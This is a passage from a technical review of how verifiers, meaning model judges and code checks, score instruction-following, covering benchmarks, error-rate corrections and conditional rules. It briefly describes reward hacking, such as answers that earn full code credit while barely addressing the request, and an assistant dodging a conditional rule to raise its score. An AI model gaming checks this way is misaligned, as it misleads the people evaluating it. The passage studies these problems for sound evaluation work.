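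IF-RewardBench also supports judging by written criteria rather than general impressions. In its second test, judges rank several answers to the same prompt. The score measures agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On system-prompt items, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.415 when it worked through a list of constraints and 0.208 when it compared whole answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.296 with the list and slightly below zero when comparing whole answers.

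Conflicts between the system prompt and the user caused some of the worst failures. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, and the user asks for five marked with dashes. Gemini 3 Flash chose the answer with five. When they compared whole answers, most judges did worse than chance on such items. A list of criteria avoids the problem because its author has already decided which instruction takes priority.

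### Validations with better results

Model judges look far more reliable in other tests. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks in *SEQUOR*. For each pair, they told a strong model to write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. Four judges recognized 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations and 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers.

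Part of the difference from IF-RewardBench comes from the mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. GPT-oss-120B, the judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main experiments, wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant answers and missed about 1% of violations. With equal numbers of each, as in SEQUOR's test, those error rates give an F1 of 0.94 on violations. In IF-RewardBench, where 74.6% of constraints are satisfied, the same rates would give 0.85, because there are more compliant answers to reject by mistake.

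That is still well above Gemini 3 Pro's average of 0.68 on IF-RewardBench, and most of the remaining gap is probably due to how the answers were produced. A model told to violate "all responses must be snarky" will write something plainly polite, whereas a model told to follow it may start out snarky and lose the tone halfway through. Such borderline cases are much more common among real failures than deliberate ones.

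The choice of constraints also helped. Canaverde and colleagues wanted objective rules, so they kept a constraint only if three judges agreed on at least 70% of test answers. They then validated those same three judges, along with a fourth. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it removes many of the rules that are hard for models to judge. The paper gives "Write a creative response" as an example of a rule to exclude, and "be warm" might have been excluded too.

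SEQUOR may also make its judges look too strict. A model can easily break a rule on purpose, but a model told to avoid all pronouns may still use one by mistake, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only some of the answers by hand. If an answer labelled compliant actually broke its rule, a judge that correctly rejected it would be counted as wrong.

The other favourable result comes from MOSAIC, the benchmark in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Two experts judged 250 answers to writing tasks, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. These were ordinary answers, and the constraints included tone, clear purpose and support for every assertion, so the test is closer to rule C than SEQUOR's is.

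Purpura and colleagues don't name the statistic behind these figures. If it is the share of matching verdicts, it could be high even if the judge is lenient. In the full results, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed about 95% of answers, averaged over nine judged constraints and seven models. On tone, it passed more than 99% of every model's answers. If the 250 answers were similar, it failed about 5% of them, so answers it wrongly failed can account for at most 5 of the 18 points of disagreement. The other 13 or more would be answers that the judge passed and the expert rejected.

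To measure a judge's error rate, an operator should test it on ordinary answers from the model being deployed, labelled by people. Violations may be rare in such a sample, so it helps to add answers that a quick search suggests are doubtful. Deliberate violations are still useful as a first test, since a judge that misses those isn't worth testing further.

### One constraint at a time or the whole list

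AdvancedIF, SEQUOR and MOSAIC give the judge one constraint at a time, while MCJudgeBench and IF-RewardBench give it the whole list. Judging constraints separately uses more tokens, because a prompt with twelve constraints needs twelve calls, each including the answer and any context the judge needs.

Wen, Niu and colleagues chose to have the judge check all the rules in a single pass. They cite their earlier work on a judge called IF-Critic as evidence that this takes less compute and that reasoning models judge better this way. A model that sees all the rules together may also be less likely to confuse one with another.

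However, MCJudgeBench suggests that the order of constraints in a list can affect a judge's verdicts. Asking about each constraint separately removes that influence. It also prevents a judge's approval of earlier constraints from biasing it in favor of later ones, though none of these benchmarks measures whether this bias occurs.

Longer lists of constraints don't seem to make verdicts less stable. For most judges in MCJudgeBench, labels changed most often on instructions with only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may divide the task more clearly. In IF-RewardBench, however, judges ranked answers less accurately when there were more constraints, so stable verdicts on a long list may still be wrong.

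These benchmarks use different judges, answers and constraints, so comparing their scores doesn't answer the question. An operator can find out for one system prompt by running the same judge both ways on a few dozen labelled replies.

### Majority votes and judges that share a family with the model

If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, one remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Wen, Niu and colleagues tried this with two judges, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-32B. Three votes raised GLM-4.6's agreement with the human ranking from 0.422 to 0.460, and five raised it to 0.484, but further votes didn't help. Qwen3-32B's agreement barely rose with three votes, from 0.285 to 0.298.

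Turning off reasoning had a larger effect on GLM-4.6, whose score fell to 0.284. Judging once with reasoning may therefore be a better use of compute than voting without reasoning. These figures measure how well the judge ranks answers, so they don't show how many individual verdicts became correct.

Voting can only remove random errors. If a judge wrongly accepts a half-satisfied constraint in 80% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will accept it about 94% of the time, so voting makes the verdicts on that constraint more consistent but wrong more often.

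A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3.5-4B, which had the third-highest accuracy on answers written by another Qwen model. They cite earlier work suggesting that judges give higher scores to text they would have been likely to write themselves. But the researchers didn't compare Qwen3.5-4B's verdicts on answers from different families, and its low macro-F1 could also be explained by leniency towards all models.

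Several of these benchmarks have this risk. In SEQUOR, GPT-oss-120B was both the judge and one of the models tested. In AdvancedIF, OpenAI's o3-mini was the judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, with an average of 77.9% against 74.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 may have been better, but a small bias toward OpenAI models would be enough to produce a gap of that size. Purpura and colleagues avoided the problem by using an OpenAI judge and testing no OpenAI models.

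Xu and colleagues point out that benchmarks with yes/no criteria still take each score from a single judge. Running a second judge from another company on the same answers would show how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. If the two judges rank a pair of models differently, people should label the answers the judges disagree on before anyone reports which model follows the system prompt better.

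## How the methods compare on the same answers

Error rates from different benchmarks can't show which kind of verifier makes fewer errors, because the benchmarks also differ in their answers and rules. In 2024, Wen, Ke and colleagues compared both methods on the same answers, but only a sixth of their questions were suited to checking by a program. Two later studies ran code and model judges on the same answers and separated the rules that a program can test from those that need interpretation.

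### Picking the better of two answers

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot experiment in *VERIF* to choose a verifier for training a model. Each item has an instruction and two answers, one that satisfies every constraint and the other that breaks at least one. The verifier should score the first answer higher.

| Verifier | Only testable rules broken | Only rules needing interpretation broken | All pairs |
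|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning judge) alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (judge without reasoning) alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B combined | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The combined method uses code to check rules about length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B to check rules about style and content. It did as well as the better of the two methods on each kind of rule, and clearly better than either method alone over all pairs.

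Most of these results are below the 50% that guessing would score, probably because of ties. A program that counts words will usually give the same score to two answers that differ only in tone. Peng and colleagues don't say how they counted ties, but 13.2% is hard to explain unless they counted them as errors. If they did, the scores show how often a verifier rated the better answer higher. They don't show the share of correct verdicts on single answers, because a judge that passes both answers is right about one of them and still gets no credit.

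Other results on the same pairs support this reading. The pairs come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which had models rate the two answers or choose between them directly. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the right answer in about 70% of pairs, compared with 37.4% for QwQ-32B in the pilot. The models differ, but a gap this large is probably due in large part to the scoring.

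Code still has an advantage over a model's direct scores when ties are rare. The earlier paper presents a system that adds code verdicts to the score of a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward models give fine-grained scores, so two answers seldom tie. The full system chose correctly in 75.5% of pairs. When Peng and colleagues replaced the code checks with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, which had also written the code, the figure fell to 60.4%.

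The published version of *VERIF* breaks the pilot down by type of rule:

| Type of rule | Code alone | QwQ-32B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 76% | 36% |
| Length | 53% | 29% |
| Format | 39% | 29% |
| Content | 8% | 31% |
| Style | 18% | 73% |

Code's 53% on length is surprisingly low, because a working word counter should separate nearly every pair in which only one answer has the right length. Some programs may have been faulty or tested the wrong limit, since GPT-4o had paraphrased the constraints and worked them into the request. The labels may also be wrong. Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as this test's annotator in a comparison of benchmarks, and a program that counted correctly would be marked wrong wherever GPT-4o miscounted.

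The judge's 73% on style may only show that two models agree about style. In IF-RewardBench, where people supplied most of the labels, judges did worse on style than on numbers and formats. IF-RewardBench is more useful to an operator who cares what customers think of a reply's tone.

Judges do seem to be weak at checking length. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a paper on a judge trained to check constraints, reports that an early version handled other rules that code can verify well but struggled with length. Its developers therefore added rule-based length checks to the training data.

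Two different benchmarks are called IFBench. Peng and colleagues' version tests verifiers on 444 pairs of answers, while Pyatkin and colleagues' version tests how well models follow instructions, using 58 types of constraint, so the scores from the two can't be compared.

### How NSVIF reaches a verdict

NSVIF, the verifier by Su and colleagues that turns an instruction into a logical formula, also combines code with a judge. It works as follows:

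1. A model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes the formula that connects them. The formula takes the form of a program for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true.
2. The model labels each constraint as logic, which code can test, or semantic, which needs interpretation.
3. For a logic constraint, the model writes a Python program. If the program crashes, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it, and after that a judge decides. For a semantic constraint, the model writes a short yes/no question for a judge.
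4. Z3 combines the verdicts and reports whether the answer satisfies the whole formula. If it doesn't, NSVIF returns the violated constraints, with the code or the judge's reasoning behind each verdict.

The solver matters when an answer should be able to pass despite failing a check. In the shop's formula, ¬*r* → *B* applies rule B only to non-refund replies, so a refund reply without a summary can still pass even though it fails the check for that rule.

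Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 pairs of an instruction and an answer. In 391 pairs the answer follows the whole instruction, and in 429 it doesn't. They compared five verifiers, all using GPT-4.1:

| Verifier | False passes, out of 429 | False fails, out of 391 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 (80.9%) | 2 (0.5%) | 57.4% |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 41 (9.6%) | 173 (44.2%) | 73.8% |
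| Judges that debate in three roles | 117 (27.3%) | 60 (15.3%) | 78.4% |
| NSVIF without code checks | 81 (18.9%) | 49 (12.5%) | 84.1% |
| NSVIF | 23 (5.4%) | 18 (4.6%) | 95.0% |

The plain judge accepted almost every answer. Optimizing its prompt made it reject nearly half of the good answers, so the optimized prompt mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

Most of NSVIF's improvement over the plain judge was achieved without code checks. The plain judge made 349 errors. The NSVIF variant without code checks, which still splits the instruction into constraints and uses the solver but has a judge decide every constraint, made 130. Adding code removed about two thirds of the remaining errors, leaving 41.

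The plain judge was also a weak baseline because it wrote only about seven tokens per item, too few to work through the constraints. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, the plain judge gave 79.6% correct verdicts, and NSVIF's lead shrank to about six points. The newest reasoning models might narrow the gap further, but Su and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

### What caused the remaining errors

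All 23 of NSVIF's false passes occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the answer while pasting it into the programs it wrote to check it. Each program then correctly tested an answer that the model under test had never given. Extraction-then-code checks risk the same copying error, but it is easy to avoid here because a program that tests the whole answer can read it from a file.

Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from wrong verdicts on semantic constraints. In another four, the generated checker failed and the judge that replaced it was wrong. One came from an invented constraint and one from altered text. None of the 41 errors came from a program that ran properly on the right text and reached the wrong verdict.

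That record is less impressive because Su and colleagues also used Python programs to label the logic constraints. A labelling program and a checking program that count words the same way will agree even where an operator would count differently. Audits against human verdicts, such as the one for CAPITU, find programs that reject good answers.

The test also gives little evidence about semantic rules. It has eight kinds of logic constraint by the paper's count and only two semantic ones, topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because they are the least subjective. To produce a bad answer, they removed a logic constraint from the instruction before GPT-4.1 wrote the text, so nearly every bad answer breaks a rule that code can test. A verifier that ignored topic and tone would have missed almost no violations and would have avoided the 12 false fails on semantic constraints. A system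 prompt full of rules like "never blame the customer" would give a very different result.

These error rates also don't measure how good an answer is. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran code checks and three model judges on the same answers from frontier models. Some answers that got full credit from the code barely addressed the request.

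### When a small model runs the system

With GPT-4o-mini, the ranking reversed, at least on F1, which Su and colleagues treat as the primary measure. NSVIF scored 37.3% and the plain judge scored 66.6%. GPT-4o-mini often sent semantic constraints to code, as the section on conversion described, and the resulting programs rejected good answers. NSVIF accepted only 24.5% of the answers that followed their instructions.

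However, this F1 score measures how well a verifier recognizes good answers, so it favors lenient judges. A verifier that accepted all 820 answers would score 64.6%, almost as much as the plain judge. NSVIF gave a larger share of correct verdicts, 60.4% against 54.1%. The reported precision and recall imply that NSVIF wrongly accepted about 7% of the bad answers and the plain judge about 84%. Neither is usable, because NSVIF rejects too many good answers and the plain judge accepts too many bad ones. An operator who mainly fears missed violations would rank them differently from the paper.

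NSVIF also uses far more tokens than the plain judge. With GPT-4.1, it read 130 million tokens over the 820 items, about 160 times as many. The variant without code checks read only 1.2 million. Most of the difference comes from writing new programs for every answer. An operator with a fixed system prompt could write each program once, review it and run it on every reply. This would use far fewer tokens and prevent the copying errors.

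### Correcting a reported score

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of a model's answers. How many really follow the rules depends on the verifier's two error rates. Let *a* be its false-pass rate, the share of bad answers it accepts, and *b* its false-fail rate, the share of good answers it rejects. If a share *t* of the answers is truly good, the observed pass rate *q* consists of the good answers that the verifier accepts and the bad ones that it misses:

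$$q=(1-b)\,t+a\,(1-t)$$

Solving for *t* gives

$$t=\frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled.

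For the plain judge in Su and colleagues' test, *a* is 347/429, or 0.809, and *b* is 2/391, or 0.005. A reported 90% then becomes

$$t=\frac{0.900-0.809}{1-0.809-0.005}\approx 0.49$$

So only about 49% of the answers would really follow their instructions. With NSVIF's error rates, the same 90% score would mean that about 94% do. Verifier errors can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

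The correction is also very sensitive to small errors when the judge is weak. Its denominator, 1 − *a* − *b*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. For the plain judge it is only 0.186, so a one-point change in the reported score moves the corrected score by more than five points. If the 90% came from 500 answers, sampling error in the score and in the two error rates would leave a 95% range of roughly 31% to 67%. The correction is enough to show that the reported 90% is far too high, but not to give a precise score.

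Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result. With the error rates of NSVIF without code checks, a reported 90% would become 104%, because that verifier rejects 12.5% of good answers and so would pass only 87.5% of a perfect model's answers. Sampling error can push a result slightly over 100%, but a large excess means that the error rates don't fit the answers being scored.

### Why error rates don't carry over

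The 49% holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on the new answers as on Su and colleagues' items, and there is little reason to expect that. The bad answers in that set mostly break rules about counts and keywords, which GPT-4.1 judges poorly. On a prompt about tone, its false-pass rate could be much lower or, if the violations are subtle, just as high. Half-satisfied constraints, like those in MCJudgeBench, might produce more false passes or more false failures.

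Even on the same questions, a judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to exam questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are Youden's *J* values for each combination:

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
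| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers than in the other model's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then make the comparison less accurate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The questions tested factual correctness rather than rule-following, but the formula could cause the same problem there.

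Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking the difference between the estimates before sharing error rates between models. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't share the rates. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing, because this can happen with a small sample even when the difference is large.

Estimating a method's false-pass rate takes many labelled replies. If 10% of a model's replies break a rule, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 violations. If the false-pass rate is near 30%, an estimate based on 20 violations has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Adding replies that look doubtful gives more violations, but then the sample can't be used to estimate how common violations are, and the added violations may be easier or harder to spot than the rest.

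Another estimator that Fiedler tests, called PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat t=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(q_{\text{all}}-q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the share of labelled replies that people consider good, and the two *q* terms are the judge's pass rates on all the replies and on the labelled ones. Suppose people consider 80% of the labelled replies good, and the judge passes 90% of those and 92% of all replies. With λ = 1, the estimate is 82%. The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate stays close to the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the method remained fairly reliable where the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates failed. It needs labelled replies from every model under test, but this isn't much work for an operator who deploys only one model.

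Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. Wen and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 between the IF-RewardBench annotators when they first judged the answers independently, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For rules about style, a corrected score is best understood as an estimate of how those particular annotators would have judged the answers.

### How errors compound over a long prompt

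A verifier that looks accurate on single constraints can still badly distort the instruction success rate (ISR), because false fails compound over a long prompt. If a prompt has twelve constraints and the verifier wrongly fails each one 3% of the time, with independent errors, a model that follows every constraint would score only 0.97<sup>12</sup> ≈ 69%.

The errors may not be independent. If one stray heading throws off several word counts, the false fails are concentrated in a few answers and more of the others pass. The share of perfect answers that pass can range from 64%, if no two checks ever err on the same answer, to 97%, if all twelve always err together. An evaluator can find out where a verifier falls in this range by running it on a few dozen answers that people consider fully compliant.

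False passes raise ISR, but they compound less than false fails. An answer that breaks three rules gets full marks only if the verifier misses all three violations. With a false-pass rate of 30% and independent errors, that happens less than 3% of the time, and false fails on the other rules can make it rarer still. On long prompts, a good model's measured ISR therefore tends to be too low.

If a model satisfies each of twelve constraints 97% of the time, and a verifier has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 3%, the reported constraint success rate (CSR) is 95%, two points below the true figure. But the reported ISR, the share of prompts on which every constraint is met, is 54% when the true one is 69%, assuming results are independent across constraints. Correcting the ISR requires error rates measured on whole prompts, like those in Su and colleagues' test, or a model of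 how the errors on single constraints combine.

Some constraints also cause more errors than others. Five of the shop's seven constraints end in a code check and two go to a judge. Suppose each code check wrongly rejects 0.5% of good replies, and the judge wrongly rejects 11.5% on each of its two constraints, the rate Canaverde and colleagues found for their judge. A perfect reply would pass all seven about 76% of the time. Flawless code checks would raise that only to 78%, while a flawless judge would raise it to almost 98%. The shop should therefore spend most of its human labelling on the judge's two questions, about warmth and blame.

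## Rules that apply only under a condition

That calculation assumed that the shop's perfect reply had to satisfy all seven constraints, but many replies have fewer to satisfy. Rule D applies only if the customer asks for a refund, and rule E only if the reply lists steps. A verifier must first determine whether a conditional rule applies, and a mistake there can distort the score even if every later check is correct.

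### Two checks for one rule

Qi and colleagues' verifier first answers the yes/no question about the trigger and tests the rest of the rule only if the answer is yes.

For rule D, looking for the form link is simple, but deciding whether the customer has asked for a refund often isn't:

| Customer's message | Is rule D in force? |
|---|---|
| "I'd like my money back." | Yes |
| "Please don't refund me, just send another one." | No |
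| "What is your refund policy?" | Unclear, because the customer may only want information |
| "The lamp arrived broken. What can you do?" | Unclear, because a refund is one possible remedy |

A program that searched for the word "refund" would get both clear cases wrong. Rule D therefore needs a model judge to detect its trigger, even though code can check the rest. The operator also has to decide how long a trigger lasts. If the customer asks for a refund and then sends an order number in the next message, rule D may or may not apply to the second reply.

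Rule E applies only if the assistant's own reply lists steps. This is easy to judge when each step has its own line, but harder when the steps share a sentence, as in "First open your account, then choose Orders, then select the parcel." If the judge counts this as a list of steps, the reply fails because the steps aren't numbered; otherwise, rule E doesn't apply.

Sometimes the operator doesn't write the condition. The shop's prompt might have a heading "Refunds" with the sentence "Give the form link first" below it. AgentIF's extraction step would add the missing "if", and the wording it chose would affect which messages the rule covers. "If the customer mentions a refund" would apply the rule to the policy question, while "if the customer asks for a refund" might not. Reviewers should check an inferred condition against messages like those in the table, because a condition that is too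 broad fails the model for replies the operator would accept.

### Scoring a rule that nothing triggered

Suppose the assistant handles 100 conversations, with one scored reply in each. In 40 of them the customer asks for a refund, and the assistant breaks rule D in 20 of those. It lists steps in 30 replies and always numbers them, and it satisfies the five unconditional constraints every time. An evaluator can treat the untriggered rules in three ways:

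| Untriggered rules | Rule D alone | CSR, all constraints | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 20/40 = 50% | 550/570 = 96.5% | 80% |
| Counted as satisfied | 80/100 = 80% | 680/700 = 97.1% | 80% |
| Labelled "not applicable" | 20/40 = 50%, with 60 not applicable | 550/570 = 96.5%, with 130 not applicable | 80% |

AgentIF drops rules whose condition is not met. Counting them as satisfied follows formal logic, in which "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Engineers who check systems against formal specifications call this kind of success vacuous, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) discusses the problem in reinforcement learning guided by logical rules.

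The instruction success rate (ISR) is the same in all three rows because a reply fails only when it breaks a rule. The ISR can differ if every rule in a prompt is conditional. If rule D were the shop's only rule, no rule would apply in 60 of the conversations. AgentIF's formula would count those 60 as successes, giving an ISR of 80%, whereas leaving them out would give 50%.

Counting untriggered rules as satisfied raises the constraint success rate (CSR), and the increase grows with the number of untriggered rules. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent 25 to 35 rules per task, but the task creates an opportunity to judge only 10 to 27 of them. If a task triggers 18 of 30 rules and the agent follows 75% of those, counting the other 12 as satisfied would raise its score from 75% to 85%.

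Huang and colleagues label a rule "not applicable" when its condition isn't met and leave it out of the denominator. This gives the same rates as dropping the rule, but it also records how often each rule applied. If the shop knows that about 40% of its customers ask for refunds and the verifier finds that trigger in only 30% of conversations, something is wrong with the trigger check.

A rule may also not apply because another rule overrides it, as when the shop tells the assistant to skip the summary for refund requests. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), the judge assesses each rule, lists the ones that other rules override, and then gives an overall verdict based on the rest. A person can check the list to see why the judge ignored a rule.

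### Applying a rule too often, or avoiding it

An assistant could score 100% on rule D by opening every reply with the refund form link, even when a customer only wants the shop's opening hours. It would lose no points for this whether the evaluator drops untriggered rules, counts them as satisfied or labels them "not applicable". If the operator objects to this behavior, the list needs a second constraint, such as "If the customer doesn't ask for a refund, don't open with the form link".

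Models do make this kind of error. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests ten models on 100 scenarios, each with a version in which an unstated constraint should affect the model's choice and a version without that constraint. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Changed its choice correctly | Acted as if the constraint always applied | Ignored the constraint in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
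| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

All ten models applied the constraint too widely more often than they ignored it. A test that used only the first version would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) appears to find the opposite. It tests exceptions to default rules in professional settings, and models missed an exception that applied in 3.5% of the relevant responses but wrongly invoked one in only 1.3%. But a model that misses an exception keeps following the default rule where it shouldn't, so both results may reflect a tendency to apply rules too widely. The error rates are also much lower, probably in part because the exceptions were documented.

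Testing a conditional rule both when its condition holds and when it doesn't can catch a model that ignores the rule as well as one that applies it at the wrong time. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* presents ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark that includes such tests. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, in Chinese if the painting contains an animal and in a different form if it doesn't. The benchmark pairs the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. GPT-4, a model from 2023, succeeded on 14.9% of the test groups with nested conditions. An operator can use the same method by running a conversation twice, changing only whether the customer asks for a refund.

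Rule E has a different weakness, because the assistant can keep the rule from applying by not listing steps. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about how to do something. One lists steps in 80 replies and numbers them in 72, for a score of 90%. The other lists steps in 20 and numbers them in 19, for a score of 95%. The second model ranks higher even though it gave far fewer customers a numbered list.

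One remedy is to compare models only where the rule applied to all of them. Huang and colleagues do this in a secondary analysis, keeping only the 72.7% of cases in which all twelve models received a clear pass or fail. But this remedy would also remove most of the questions for which the second model avoided listing steps. A better remedy for the shop is to add the rule "If the customer asks how to do something, list the steps". The customer's message triggers this rule, so it applies however the assistant replies.

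### Constraints that depend on an earlier choice

ComplexBench penalizes a wrong branch more heavily than AgentIF does. Some of its yes/no questions depend on others, and a "no" to one makes every question that depends on it a "no" as well. If *r<sub>q</sub>* is the verdict on question *q*, and Dep(*q*) is the set of questions it depends on, the final verdict is

$$r'_q=r_q\wedge\bigwedge_{p\in \mathrm{Dep}(q)}r_p$$

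Wen, Ke and colleagues use ten questions to check an answer about the *Mona Lisa*. The first three check whether the answer begins by describing the painting, whether the description is accurate, and whether it has fewer than 100 words. The fourth checks whether the model correctly judged that the painting contains no animal. The last six, on the year of creation, the background and the painting's impact, all depend on the fourth.

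An answer that wrongly takes the animal branch can therefore score at most 3 out of 10. If it satisfied all of the last six questions, scoring the questions separately would give it 9 out of 10.

This dependency rule brought the scores slightly closer to human judgment. People compared 500 pairs of answers, and the automatic scores agreed with them on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of about 20 pairs. However, the judge's errors can also spread to dependent questions. If it wrongly fails the fourth question, six correct verdicts turn into failures too.

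*LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version to train models. When an instruction sets out steps in order, a failure at one step reduces the credit for later steps but doesn't remove it. For a conditional rule, only the branch that applies counts.

ComplexBench also avoids missed triggers, because the people who wrote the questions for each painting knew whether it contained an animal. An operator with a fixed set of test conversations can avoid them for rule D by labelling the refund requests in advance. That won't work for rule E, because nobody can know whether a reply will list steps until the model writes it.

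### When the verifier misses a trigger

In the shop's 100 conversations, the assistant followed rule D in 20 of the 40 refund cases. The table shows how this 50% rate changes when the verifier makes mistakes about the trigger but judges the replies correctly. For the last row, we assume that the ten extra replies don't open with the form link, since those customers never asked for a refund.

| Verifier's decisions about the trigger | Replies scored | Violations found | Compliance, untriggered cases dropped | Compliance, untriggered cases counted as satisfied |
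|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Misses 10, of which 5 are violations | 30 | 15 | 50% | 85% |
| Misses 10, of which 8 are violations | 30 | 12 | 60% | 88% |
| Misses 10, of which 2 are violations | 30 | 18 | 40% | 82% |
| Finds all 40 and wrongly adds 10 others | 50 | 30 | 40% | 70% |

If the verifier drops untriggered cases, missing triggers evenly doesn't change the measured rate, although it leaves fewer replies to base it on. The rate goes wrong when violations and compliant replies are not equally likely to be missed. Let *k* be the true compliance rate, *m<sub>s</sub>* the share of compliant cases whose trigger the verifier misses, and *m<sub>v</sub>* the same share for violations. Without false triggers, the measured rate is

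$$\frac{k(1-m_s)}{k(1-m_s)+(1-k)(1-m_v)}$$

In the third row, *k* is 0.5, *m<sub>s</sub>* is 2/20 and *m<sub>v</sub>* is 8/20, which gives 60%. If untriggered cases count as satisfied, missed triggers raise the score even when *m<sub>s</sub>* and *m<sub>v</sub>* are equal, because each violation with a missed trigger counts as a pass.

The verifier will probably miss the trigger more often when the assistant has broken the rule. For example, a customer who writes "The lamp arrived broken. What can you do?" may be asking for a refund indirectly. If the assistant misses the request, it won't give the form link, and a judge with similar weaknesses may fail to detect the request too.

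A violation can also make it harder for a judge to recognise that a rule's condition was met. *CompliBench* (2026) tests whether judges can find broken guidelines in conversations. Its manual review of GPT-5's errors found that the judge most often picked the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the workflow. This caused 57.2% of the reviewed errors on compliant turns and 70.3% on turns with a violation. On the turns with a violation, the agent's wrong behaviour resembled a different stage, so GPT-5 matched it to that stage and missed the violation. These percentages are shares of the reviewed errors, so they don't show how often GPT-5 missed a condition overall.

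The shop's judge could make the same mistake. If the assistant answers a refund request with advice on repairing the lamp, the judge may take the exchange for a repair conversation, to which rule D doesn't apply. The judge should therefore decide whether rule D's condition is met without seeing the reply. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) has a judge select the rules that apply to a task. It goes further and hides what each rule requires, so that the judge can't select a rule just because its action looks useful.

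That judge must also answer "no" whenever the condition is ambiguous. This may work well for selecting rules, but in an evaluation it would exclude the broken lamp case without recording any doubt. An "unsure" label would let a person decide. People should also review a sample of the conversations that the verifier marked as untriggered, because all the missed triggers are there. In the third row, 10 of those 70 conversations were refund requests, so a random sample of 35 would contain about five.

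### AgentIF's results from 2025

The models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2025 satisfied conditional constraints much less often than plain ones. The nine models with the highest CSR satisfied 35.0% to 41.5% of triggered conditional constraints and 54.9% to 59.8% of plain ones. The gap was 13 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for GPT-4o.

Qi and colleagues suggest that models often misjudge whether the condition holds. To test this, they took every conditional constraint that o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 had failed to follow, removed the condition so that the constraint always applied, and ran the model again. They attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition if the model now succeeded, and to an inability to follow the constraint itself if it failed again. Misjudged conditions accounted for over 30% of the failures.

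That share could explain most of the gap. If 30% of GPT-4o's failures on conditional constraints had been successes, its score would have risen from 35.1% to about 55%, close to its 58.0% on plain constraints. DeepSeek-R1 would have reached 59%, slightly above its 56.1% on plain constraints.

However, the experiment can't separate the model's mistakes from the verifier's. Suppose GPT-4o, as the verifier, wrongly decided that a customer had asked for a refund, and the tested model correctly left out the form link. The verifier would record a failure. Once the condition was removed, the model would include the link and pass, so the earlier failure would be wrongly attributed to the model misreading the trigger.

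Removing the condition also makes the rule shorter and more prominent, which might help even a model that had interpreted the condition correctly. A useful control would reword the condition instead of removing it and count how many failures disappear. The experiment also covers only failures on rules that the verifier marked as triggered, so it doesn't measure how often models applied a rule when they shouldn't have.

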